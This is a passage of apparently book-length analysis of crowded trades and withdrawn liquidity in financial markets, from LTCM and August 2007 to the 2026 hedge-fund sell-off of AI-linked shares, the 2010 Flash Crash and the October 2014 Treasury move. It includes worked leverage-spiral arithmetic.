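A crowded trade had collapsed in the bond market nine years earlier. The bond trader John Meriwether set up the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1993 with a group that included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund specialised in arbitrage, buying an asset and selling a very similar one that costs slightly more. The price differences were tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

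In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors moved their money into the safest bonds. LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August alone. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people involved and studied the price movements for *Long-Term Capital Management and the sociology of arbitrage* (2003). He argued that LTCM's success had led other traders to imitate it, until their overlapping positions formed a "superportfolio". In his view, high leverage made LTCM vulnerable, but prices moved against it on so many trades at once because traders who had lost money in Russia were selling positions that LTCM also held.

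MacKenzie found that other arbitrageurs fled the market even though arbitrage should have become more rewarding as prices moved further from their usual relationships. A firm that has to repay a lender this week cannot wait for a profit next month, even if that profit is certain.

Khandani and Lo also tested their contrarian strategy on data from August and September 1998 and found no sign that the crisis among bond traders had spread to share-trading funds. They suggest three reasons why 2007 was different: more money was in the share strategies, those strategies used more leverage, and more firms traded both bonds and shares, which connected funds that had looked separate in 1998.

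### How one sale forces the next

The investor whose lender made her sell after a 10% fall is one case of a general formula, which shows why leverage and crowding are so much worse together than apart. A fund with capital E and a target leverage of L owns assets worth LE. If their price falls by a fraction r, the loss cuts its capital to E(1 − Lr). It can then hold only LE(1 − Lr) of assets, but it still has LE(1 − r), so it must sell the difference:

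LE(1 − r) − LE(1 − Lr) = L(L − 1)E·r.

A fund with $10 million of capital and leverage of 8 holds $80 million of assets. If those assets fall 2%, it has $78.4 million of assets and $8.4 million of capital. At the same leverage, that capital supports only $67.2 million of assets, so the fund has to sell $11.2 million, or 14% of its original assets.

The sale then moves the price. Suppose each $1 million sold lowers it by 0.1%, and call this fraction c. Selling $11.2 million causes a further fall of 1.12%, which forces a second sale, and so on. Each fall is a fixed multiple k of the one before, where

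k = c·L(L − 1)E.

In this example, k is 0.001 × 8 × 7 × 10 = 0.56. Adding up all the rounds gives

total fall = r(1 + k + k² + …) = r/(1 − k) = 2%/0.44 ≈ 4.5%.

One leveraged fund turns an initial fall of 2% into a total fall of about 4.5%. If a second, identical fund owns the same assets, both must sell in every round, so k, the ratio of each fall to the one before, doubles to 1.12. Each fall is then larger than the last, and on these assumptions the decline stops only when outside buyers arrive.

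| Leverage | First forced sale by one fund | Total fall with one fund | Total fall with two funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $0.4 million | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | $2.4 million | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 6 | $6.0 million | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 8 | $11.2 million | 4.5% | No limit |

At a leverage of 2, the second fund makes almost no difference. At a leverage of 8, it can determine whether the first fund fails, and the first fund's manager may not know that it exists. If she tested only the effect of her own sales, she would expect a total fall of 4.5%, which her fund would survive because it fails only at 12.5%.

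This is a first-order approximation, so it is less accurate for large changes. It keeps capital at $10 million, although each loss shrinks the fund and therefore its next sale. If capital shrinks with each round, the total fall is about 4.0% for one fund. With two funds, the decline does eventually stop by itself, but only after the price has fallen about 10% and each fund has lost nearly three-fifths of its capital. Market-neutral funds have a slightly worse problem, because the shares they have shorted become more expensive as they lose money. If every position moves 2% against such a fund, it must cut its holdings by L²E·r, or $12.8 million instead of $11.2 million.

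The calculation also assumes that lenders leave the limit at 8. In their 2009 paper *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen explain why lenders may lower it. Traders need borrowed money to buy what others want to sell, so liquidity depends on how easily traders can borrow. Borrowing also depends on liquidity, because lenders demand more security when an asset becomes harder to sell. A fall in either can therefore reduce the other, which they call a liquidity spiral.

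They distinguish two kinds of spiral. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital and force them to sell, much as in the calculation above. In a margin spiral, lenders react to the falling prices by allowing less leverage. Suppose the lender lowers the fund's limit from 8 to 6 after the first 2% fall. The fund's $8.4 million of capital can then support only $50.4 million of assets, so it must sell $28 million instead of $11.2 million. In their model, the market stays liquid and lenders stay lenient when traders have plenty of capital, but past a certain point a very small further loss can suddenly make the market illiquid and lenders strict.

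Nobody has measured k for August 2007, because that would require knowing the leverage and holdings of every fund involved. The arithmetic shows only that a moderate sale could have set off losses as large as the ones that occurred.

### Who bought in the end

The losses stopped on Friday 10 August. By the close on Monday, all five portfolios that Khandani and Lo had built from common rankings were within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th. Khandani and Lo suggest two possible reasons, which could both be true. The funds that had to sell may have finished, and investors with spare money may have noticed that many shares were suddenly cheap for reasons unrelated to the companies.

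Such investors could act quickly because the shares traded on public exchanges, where anyone could see the prices and buy. Khandani and Lo suspect that the losses would have been considerably larger, and the recovery much slower, in assets that trade privately and seldom. LTCM's case supports this, since the fund held many such assets and its crisis went on for weeks. MacKenzie describes in *Arbitrage* how a consortium of large banks finally put new capital into the fund. The banks were LTCM's rivals, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had brought them together.

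In August 2007, rivals corrected the prices without any such help, and the reward was large. An investor who followed the contrarian strategy from Wednesday's close and held for five trading days made 8.2% without extra leverage. But the same positions lost 4% on the first of those days. At 8:1 leverage, that would have been a 16% loss by Thursday evening, and a fund that had already lost that much since Tuesday was unlikely to have a lender willing to wait.

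## How hedge funds left the same AI shares in autumn 2026

In October 2026, several kinds of hedge fund sold the same shares at the same time, as similar funds had done in August 2007. Most of the shares were in companies that make chips, run data centres or supply electricity for artificial intelligence. The banks and news agencies that tracked the selling offered no evidence that AI models chose the trades.

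Most of the figures come from prime brokers, the bank departments that lend money and shares to hedge funds and so can see many of their positions. Goldman Sachs, one of the largest, reports on three groups of funds. Stock pickers study individual companies, then buy some shares and short others. Systematic funds let computer programs choose their trades, as the quantitative funds of 2007 did. Multi-strategy firms divide their money among many separate teams. An investor with money in all three would hope they rarely lose heavily on the same day.

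From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day, according to a Goldman note quoted in a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). They did on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026, and on 22 October all three lost more than 1%.

### One theme in three kinds of fund

Stock pickers came to depend on AI shares because the returns had been so high. In mid-2026, Goldman Sachs (2026) attributed nearly 85% of their gross alpha, roughly their return above the wider market's, to AI. Half of the institutions it surveyed planned to put more money into hedge funds in the second half of the year. A manager who had avoided AI shares would have had a poor record to show these investors.

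Systematic funds could buy the same shares without any opinion about AI. Many follow momentum, buying the shares that have risen most and shorting those that have lagged. Momentum shares had done well for two years, especially companies linked to AI and robotics. Hedge funds' bets on momentum shares reached a multiyear high in June, according to Morgan Stanley data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens*. Momentum is also the kind of trade in which, by Stein's account, buyers cannot tell when too many others have joined.

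Multi-strategy firms employ both kinds of trader, so one firm could own the same shares through several teams. Bruno Schneller, whose company invests in hedge funds, told Reuters that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

There had been warnings before the autumn. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer sharp losses amid AI-led tech sell-off* reports that multi-strategy firms' share portfolios lost 1.9% in a day, probably during the February episode, as funds rushed out of popular technology companies. July was much worse for stock pickers focused on Asia, where many of the chipmakers are. They lost an average of 18.6% between the start of the month and 28 July, according to Hedgeweek's *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman* (2026).

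Some managers had already become cautious by May, when Goldman Sachs' clients were taking profits on chip shares, though AI remained a core theme (Goldman Sachs, *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks*, 2026). Funds reduced their AI holdings further over the summer but still had plenty left to sell in October.

### The October losses

From 8 to 14 October, hedge funds were net sellers of AI shares for five trading days in a row, as measured by Goldman's basket of about 100 chip, data-centre, cloud-computing and power companies. The selling reversed all their net buying since early 2025, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Some of the money went into healthcare and consumer staples.

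On Thursday 15 October, stock pickers lost 0.9%, and systematic and multi-strategy funds each lost about 1%. South Korea's main share index, which is heavy with chipmakers, fell 8%. Higher-than-expected US inflation had made further interest-rate rises more likely, which hurts companies that must borrow to build data centres. Goldman's note suggests that selling had peaked the day before, when funds cut their positions by roughly twice as much.

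A week later the losses were larger. Stock pickers lost 1.4% in one day, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy firms 1.9%, according to Goldman data obtained by Bloomberg and summarised in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. More than two-thirds of hedge funds lost money that day.

Over all of October, stock pickers lost 3.5% and systematic funds lost 3.6%. October was the first month since Goldman began tracking them in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. Their losses were almost identical even though people choose the shares in one group and programs choose them in the other.

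The most surprising losses in October were at market-neutral funds, which lost 2.48% while the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%. Multi-strategy funds lost 1.69%. These figures come from the research firm PivotalPath, in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. For both types of fund, October ranked among the worst tenth of months in the past decade.

The funds' errors were strongly correlated, but their results varied widely. Value Aligned Research Advisors, a fund focused on AI, lost 33%. Among the large multi-strategy firms, Balyasny lost 3.4% and Millennium 2.3%, but Citadel's main fund gained 1.7%, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*.

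### How a loss limit becomes a sale

Multi-strategy firms pitch investors an argument similar to the multipolar-balance argument. They hire many independent teams, hoping that any one team's mistakes will be small compared with the others' gains. Thoelcke (2026) explains in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* that each team works under tight risk limits.

Suppose a firm has 50 teams, each with $1 billion of shares, and any team that loses 3% must sell half its remaining shares. In an ordinary month, two teams might reach the limit for unrelated reasons. Together they sell about $1 billion, and the other 48 can buy the shares if they look cheap. Now suppose all 50 own the same shares, which fall 3%. Every team reaches its limit, and together they must sell about $24 billion. The rule protects the firm well only when teams reach their limits separately.

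A limit on daily swings can force a team to sell before it has lost anything. If a firm allows each team a typical daily gain or loss of $10 million, a team can hold $1 billion of shares that usually move 1% a day. If those shares start moving 2% a day, it can hold only $500 million. These examples are simplified, and firms keep their actual limits private.

There is some evidence of this behaviour in October. The Swiss bank UBS found that multi-strategy managers had cut their positions substantially, according to Hedgeweek's *AI selloff hits equity hedge funds as UBS favours market-neutral strategies*. Millennium was withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers after both lost money. But nobody has published how many teams reached their limits, so the share of the selling that limits forced is unknown.

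### Selling longs and buying back shorts

A fund can reduce risk by selling shares it owns, called long positions, or by buying back shares it has shorted, called covering. Prime brokers therefore track two kinds of leverage. Gross leverage is the fund's long positions plus its short positions, divided by its capital. Net leverage is the long positions minus the short positions, divided by capital.

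A fund with $100 of capital, $120 of long positions and $60 of shorts has gross leverage of 180% and net leverage of 60%. If it sells $20 of its longs, gross leverage falls to 160% and net to 40%. If it also covers $20 of its shorts, gross leverage falls to 140% but net returns to 60%. A fund can therefore exit its trades quickly while its net leverage barely changes.

In October, hedge funds mostly sold AI shares they already held rather than betting against them. Net leverage across Goldman's clients fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4%, and sales of existing long positions were four times as large as new short sales. In technology shares the ratio was 3.5 to one, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*.

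Hedge funds were also covering shorts, though on a smaller scale, which hurt other funds that had shorted the same shares. On 22 October the most concentrated shorts came under more pressure in the second half of the day. UBS noted that some portfolios lost money on both their longs and their shorts, which helps explain how a market-neutral fund could do worse than the market.

Quantitative funds had gone through a smaller version of this exit a year earlier. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) describes four days in which funds rushed to leave crowded trades and lost money on both long and short positions. The 2026 episode was broader because it also affected stock pickers.

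### November's losses and recoveries

Share prices rose briefly after the US midterm elections on 3 November. Some investors had begun to rebuild their positions by 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 6.4%, its largest one-day fall since March 2020.

Funds that trade shares cut risk that week at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Morgan Stanley data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Net leverage at Morgan Stanley's American clients fell five percentage points in one day, to 42%. In Asia, stock pickers did most of the selling, while multi-strategy funds, quantitative funds and macro funds (which bet on economic trends) reduced their shorts. Some funds were therefore buying while others sold, but a fund that buys shares to cover a short is closing its own trade, not necessarily supporting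 anyone else's.

Hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025, according to JPMorgan data (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*). The chipmaker Nvidia fell 23%. Goldman's traders said that hedge funds had cut leverage to a five-year low but that other institutions were still fairly heavily invested (Hedgeweek, *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*). Investors who had not rushed to sell therefore still held many shares, yet prices kept falling.

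Several of the biggest multi-strategy firms still made a profit in November. Point72 gained 2.4%, according to Bloomberg figures in Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*. The table shows four other funds' results for October and November.

| Fund | October 2026 | November 2026 | Year to end of November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citadel Wellington | +1.7% | +0.1% | +15.3% |
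| Millennium | −2.3% | +0.9% | +6.6% |
| Balyasny | −3.4% | +1.5% | −1.2% |
| Quantedge | +7.2% | −9.4% | +45% |

Millennium and Balyasny may have recovered because they had already cut the positions that hurt them, but monthly returns aren't enough to confirm this. Their gains show that some large competitors stayed healthy, but not that they bought what their rivals were selling, since a fund can also profit by shorting falling shares or trading something else. Quantedge had the best October return of the four and by far the worst in November, so a fund that escapes one joint loss may not be a dependable backstop in the next.

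### Crowding and bad news

On 22 October, Goldman's basket of hedge funds' favourite shares fell 4.2%, its largest one-day drop since 2011. The Nasdaq 100 fell 2.9%. Over the month, chip shares fell 15.6%, while the S&P 500 barely moved. Many funds selling the same shares at once would produce this pattern, but so would bad news about AI, because many of the funds' favourites were AI companies. The published summaries of Goldman's data do not separate AI companies that many funds owned from similar ones that few did, so they cannot show whether the funds' selling caused the falls.

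Losses on shorts seem to be stronger evidence of crowding when the shorted companies are unrelated to AI, because bad news about AI should not raise their share prices. But some funds may have shorted businesses they expected AI to damage, and doubts about AI would be good news for them.

Investors had started to ask how AI companies would pay for their data centres, and bonds issued by CoreWeave, a data-centre operator, fell so far that they yielded more than 15%. Thoelcke quotes Bloomberg's Michael Ball as saying that in October investors stopped treating AI spending as a source of growth and began worrying about financing, local opposition and electricity. After the midterms they also worried about tighter regulation. In November, Nvidia faced regulatory scrutiny and investigations into parts of its business and financial reporting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold a record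 $119.5 billion of shares, which raised doubts about how much money would be left for other shares. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, however, was still up 103% on the year before.

By 20 November the Nasdaq 100 was 19.8% below its 6 October peak. JPMorgan observed that heavy hedge-fund selling has usually led to a rebound within a month, but had not this time. If forced selling had been the main cause, prices should have recovered once it ended, as most did within days in August 2007.

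UBS blamed the big sell-off in July mainly on funds leaving crowded chip positions, and the one in October more on doubts about AI spending and financing. By late November, Morgan Stanley thought that hedge funds' trades were moving prices less than in October and that selling by systematic investors mattered more. Goldman estimated that trend-following funds had sold $57 billion of shares in a month. Crowding probably explains why such different funds lost money on the same October days, but the news better explains why prices stayed down.

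If news was the main reason the funds sold, that gives little support to the argument that competing AI agents balance each other. A shared belief can make funds fail together as easily as a shared need for cash, and these funds had all come to rely on continued enthusiasm for AI.

### What prime brokers can see

Khandani and Lo had to infer the selling in August 2007 from public prices and trades. Prime brokers can see much more, and sooner. Goldman could tell clients within a day whether funds were selling longs or covering shorts, and in which industries. Its November analysis covered 1,001 funds with $5.1 trillion in positions.

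Each bank sees only the business that funds do with it, and large funds often use several banks. The published averages don't show what individual funds did, and they leave out most of the buyers, so they cannot show whether healthy rivals or ordinary investors bought what the funds sold. Goldman's net leverage of 73.4% covers all its hedge-fund clients, while Morgan Stanley's 42% covers only American funds that trade shares, so the gap between them means little.

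Some figures conflict even when they describe the same group. Reuters, citing Goldman, put stock pickers' gain for the year at 14.3% on 15 October. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* put it at 8.8% a week later, but also reported a loss of only 3.8% for October to that point. The reported daily losses are more consistent.

A prime broker records what a fund bought or sold but usually cannot see how the fund made the decision. Some of the systematic funds may well have used machine learning, but the published data do not separate their trades from those of funds with simpler programs.

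## How algorithms withdrew liquidity in May 2010 and October 2014

Khandani and Lo could only infer that some market makers had stopped trading in August 2007, but investigators of two later episodes had records that identified each trader. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. On 15 October 2014, the prices of US government bonds shot up and fell back within twelve minutes. Fast trading programs were very active in both markets, and nobody has found news that explains either move.

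### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500. The E-mini trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where no firm is required to act as market maker. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) says that traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Bart Chilton was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

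The CFTC and the SEC published a joint report that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study of the same afternoon by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its timeline at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the regulators, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

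The first buyers included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs who bought E-minis while selling the underlying shares. The high-frequency traders soon began selling what they had bought, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume" in remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

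The mutual fund company's program responded to this activity by selling faster. If 1,000 contracts change hands ten times in a minute, the recorded volume is 10,000, and a program with a 9% target will try to sell another 900 in the next minute. But the repeated trading has not brought in any new investors who want to keep the contracts.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In the last half-second the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, Duffy (2010), the CME's chairman, told the US Senate's banking committee. Those contracts were worth about $60 million.

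At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The CME had designed it to act when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price beyond a set range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could be filled. The market then reopened with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the plunge.

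CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing liquidity. The timing supports this, and so does the large seller's behaviour. Its program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold the remaining 40,000 contracts while prices were rising, so the recovery began because buyers came back.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Arbitrageurs had carried the selling into the share market. Many market makers in shares used programs that paused automatically after a large price move. The regulators found that some firms then widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely.

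Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", which are offers to buy at about a penny. Market makers had posted them to satisfy a duty to quote prices and never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors who had asked their brokers to sell automatically if a price fell. CNNMoney (2010) reported that, at the worst point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down nearly 1,000 points and the market had lost about $1 trillion in value.

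### What the fastest accounts did

Kirilenko and colleagues had the CME's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buying and selling accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by what each had done on the three days before the crash. An account counted as an intermediary if it

- traded at least ten contracts on one of those days,
- ended the day with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its trading volume, and
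- kept its position during the day within a narrow band, typically 0.5% of its volume.

The 16 intermediaries with the most trades were labelled High Frequency Traders, and the others, about 190 on an average day, were labelled Market Makers. The labels describe only how the accounts traded, since none of them had a duty to make a market. Accounts were classified using only their trading on earlier days, so an account that behaved differently in the crash stayed in its group.

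The 16 fast accounts kept trading on 6 May. Their share of all trading fell from 34.2% to 28.6%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

To find out whether the accounts traded differently as prices fell, the researchers estimated this equation for each group, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ Δpₜ₋ᵢ + error.

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δyₜ is the change since the previous second, and Δpₜ₋ᵢ is the price change i seconds earlier, for i from 0 to 20. δ was negative for both groups, which means that each tended to reduce whatever position it had built up. The groups differed in β₀, their response to the price change in the same second. Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell, as textbook market makers do, while High Frequency Traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell.

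Kirilenko and colleagues then let every coefficient differ during the crash. As prices fell, the Market Makers' pattern changed, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change significantly, apart from one minor coefficient. The High Frequency Traders usually took the last contracts on offer at a price just before it moved. On the three earlier days, they did 34% of the trading that used up standing offers to sell, but 58% of it just before a price rise. They behaved in much the same way on 6 May.

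The result undermines the popular story that high-frequency traders normally steady the market but panicked during the fall. However, the fall lasted less than 14 minutes, so a statistical test could miss a modest change in their behaviour. The data also contain only completed trades, so they can't show which firms cancelled the buy orders that disappeared.

### Why nobody was left to hold the contracts

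The 16 fast accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, on 6 May or on the days before, which is an average of 250 contracts, or about $14 million, per account. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500 in total. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. All the intermediaries together could have held at most a fifth of that excess.

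Such a limit makes sense for the firm that sets it. The price dropped 12.75 points in the half-second before the pause. At $50 a point per contract, a firm holding 250 contracts lost about $160,000, and a firm holding all 30,000 would have lost about $19 million. Intermediaries earn a little on each trade and expect to sell again within seconds or minutes, so they aren't compensated for the risk of holding a large position.

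A firm at its limit usually plans to sell to another firm, often one with the same plan. Suppose ten such firms can hold 250 contracts each. Once they hold 2,500 in total, each can buy another contract only by selling one, and sales among the ten do not increase the number they can hold together. The market looks busy for a few seconds because firms at their limits are rapidly trading contracts with each other.

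Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts bought earlier in the decline, filling the best available buy orders, and prices dropped further. The slower Market Makers kept their contracts until after the pause. Most of the 30,000 contracts went to a third group of accounts, which Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders. These accounts could hold more, probably because many were selling shares at the same time and so had little to lose if the whole market fell.

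In 2010 the mutual fund company's program sold $1.9 billion of one contract in 13 minutes, which required buyers willing to hold that contract until the next day. Knight's rivals had a much easier task in 2012, when the whole market had to absorb a net imbalance of only about $350 million.

### The dispute over causes

News organisations widely identified the large seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, although the regulators did not name it. The company had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors, according to CNNMoney. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order large but basically unremarkable, since the firm had made similar trades for decades. Chilton also concluded that there was no single culprit. The company's selling method was unusual, though, because its program ignored price and so could not slow down as buyers ran out.

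Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade at once against existing buy orders, so other firms must have pushed the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the seller's own trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. On 6 May 2010 his program had kept up to about $200 million of sell orders just above the market price for over two hours, which other traders' programs could treat as a sign of heavy selling to come. He switched it off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so although his orders may have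 made buyers more cautious, they cannot explain why so few buyers were left five minutes later.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen look for the cause in the links between markets. The E-mini and SPY, a fund that owns the shares in the S&P 500, should move together. If the E-mini becomes slightly cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, so a seller of E-minis can also reach buyers in the share market. Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down, which left the large seller with only the buyers in the futures market and made the sale very expensive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen compares the early signs to the mild waves that precede an earthquake's damaging ones, and urges closer monitoring of cross-market arbitrage.

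Their account seems to conflict with the finding that Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, absorbed most of the selling. Both can be true if the arbitrage worked for about the first ten minutes and then failed. Chilton, by contrast, blamed arbitrageurs for spreading the disruption between markets. The same trades that brought more buyers to the E-mini also lowered share prices.

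Euromoney suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a red herring. Passing contracts around does not seem to have caused the shortage of buyers. Gensler said the sale needed buyers who would hold the contracts for more than a few seconds. But the trading still did harm, because it raised the volume that controlled the large seller's program. These accounts disagree about what started the plunge, but all are consistent with a market in which very few traders were willing to hold what others sold.

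### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries, which trade in one of the world's largest and most liquid markets. Traders usually quote a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. Yields fall when prices rise. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

At 8:30 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the US government released retail sales figures that were slightly worse than economists expected. In *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, a 2015 report from the U.S. Department of the Treasury, staff of five US agencies estimated that a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year Treasury yield by about 2 basis points. It fell 11 in 25 minutes. The report concentrates on a larger move an hour later. From 9:33 to 9:39 the yield fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, equivalent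 to a price rise of roughly 1.4% for a ten-year bond, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%.

The yield moved within a 37-basis-point range over the whole day but finished only 6 basis points below its previous close. Only three days since 1998 had wider ranges, and all three followed major policy announcements. The staff found no such news to explain the twelve-minute move, and no exceptionally large trade or obvious error that directly caused it.

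Crowding explains part of the day's fall in yields better than it explains the minutes between 9:33 and 9:45. By the end of September, funds using borrowed money had built record bets that short-term interest rates would rise. As rates fell instead, the funds closed these bets over the next two weeks and on October 15, which probably lowered yields further. But unlike the quantitative funds of August 2007, no group of traders changed its overall holdings much during those minutes.

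Trading also continued throughout. Volume was six to ten times its usual level, and the price rose and fell step by step instead of jumping. But market depth, the quantity of bonds that traders were offering to buy or sell at any moment, had shrunk. In the ten-year bond it was about 20% of its average for that time of day. Near the start, someone bought 3,000 ten-year futures contracts, worth about $300 million, and another purchase of 2,100 followed 22 seconds later. Orders of this size were common on other days, but this time other traders did not fully replace the offers these two had used up.

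### Which firms kept quoting

The U.S. Department of the Treasury report distinguishes bank-dealers, which trade for customers as well as themselves, from principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer. The second group are often called high-frequency traders, but the staff avoided that term because they found it hard to define.

Principal trading firms kept quoting throughout, with their buying and selling prices close together, but for much smaller amounts. They accounted for most of the lost depth because they normally supply most of it. Bank-dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. For short periods while prices were rising, they had few or no offers to sell on the electronic platforms where dealers and trading firms trade with one another. The trading firms' share of the best bids and offers there then rose to about 80% because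 the dealers had pulled back even more.

The dealers kept serving their own customers. The New York Fed's *October 15 Dealer to Customer Analysis* shows that the prices they quoted to customers who requested quotes electronically generally stayed close together, apart from a temporary widening. A dealer can thus withdraw from one part of a market while working normally in another.

Some principal trading firms' programs also bought as the price rose. Most of this buying in the first six minutes increased the firms' existing positions. It therefore doesn't fit an explanation the staff considered, that market makers who had sold too many bonds were buying some back to reduce their risk. Other programs in the same group sold about as much at the same time, so the group's total holdings barely changed.

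Here, rivals took opposite sides without stabilising the price. The selling programs supplied enough bonds to prevent sudden price jumps, but at steadily higher prices, which the buying programs kept paying. Some firms also traded with themselves, with one part of the firm buying what another was selling. The staff could not say whether this self-trading was related to the price moves.

The price turned at about 9:39. Futures traders could see only the ten price levels nearest the current one on each side. As the price rose, several large sell orders at higher prices came into view, and the price began to fall before it reached most of them. The staff could not establish that these orders caused the reversal, but if they did, evidence of large sellers was enough to turn the price. Sarao had exploited the same sensitivity to visible orders. The Treasury episode weakens the case that the five-second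 pause in trading was essential in 2010, since a similar reversal happened without one.

### Leaving, offering less and joining the move

"Correlated withdrawal" is a tempting name for both episodes, but it covers three kinds of behaviour that did not always occur together.

| Behaviour | 6 May 2010 | 15 October 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the market | Many market makers in individual shares left. The fastest E-mini traders stayed. | Dealers briefly removed most or all offers to sell on the interdealer platforms. Some traders switched off automated quoting. |
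| Offering less, or at worse prices | Buy orders for the E-mini fell below 1% of their morning level. | Principal trading firms cut the size of their orders, and dealers widened their prices. |
| Trading with the move | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. | Some principal trading firms, and dealers in futures, bought as prices rose. |

Algorithms clearly withdrew liquidity from individual shares in May 2010. That description fits the fastest E-mini traders badly, because they traded more than usual and had never been willing to hold large positions. In October 2014, firms reduced the size of their offers, but most of them stayed in the market and traded heavily.

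Firms can all offer less at the same time without copying one another. Suppose each of N firms sets the size of its quotes so that a typical price swing would cost it no more than B dollars. If a typical swing is σ dollars per bond, each firm offers B/σ bonds, and

market depth = N × B/σ.

If σ rises fivefold, depth falls by 80%, about as much as it did in the ten-year Treasury. Doubling the number of firms would help by doubling depth on good and bad days alike, but depth would still fall by 80%. Even firms with different owners, code and views on interest rates fail together, because they all measure the same volatility and respond to it in the same prudent way. In 2014 their caution could also reinforce itself, since thinner offers let each trade move the price further, which raised σ again. The rule is an illustration, and firms' actual rules are private, but the agencies' staff describe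 both smaller orders and wider gaps between buying and selling prices as ways of managing risk.

Trading was also concentrated in a few firms. Of 37 principal trading firms in the cash market for Treasury bonds, the ten most active did 94% of the group's trading. A standard index of concentration for those ten was about 0.23, equivalent to slightly more than four firms of equal size. If two or three of them cut their orders at once, the smaller firms could not easily replace those orders.

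A duty to keep quoting would affect only firms that stop quoting. Principal trading firms kept quoting throughout the 2014 event, so they would have met it, and the stub quotes of 2010 show that a market maker can obey such a rule with useless offers. A duty to quote a minimum size at a reasonable price would do more, but it would also force firms to take on larger positions than they want when prices are moving fastest. They would presumably expect to earn enough on ordinary days to cover the cost.

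## How rival algorithms behave on ordinary trading days

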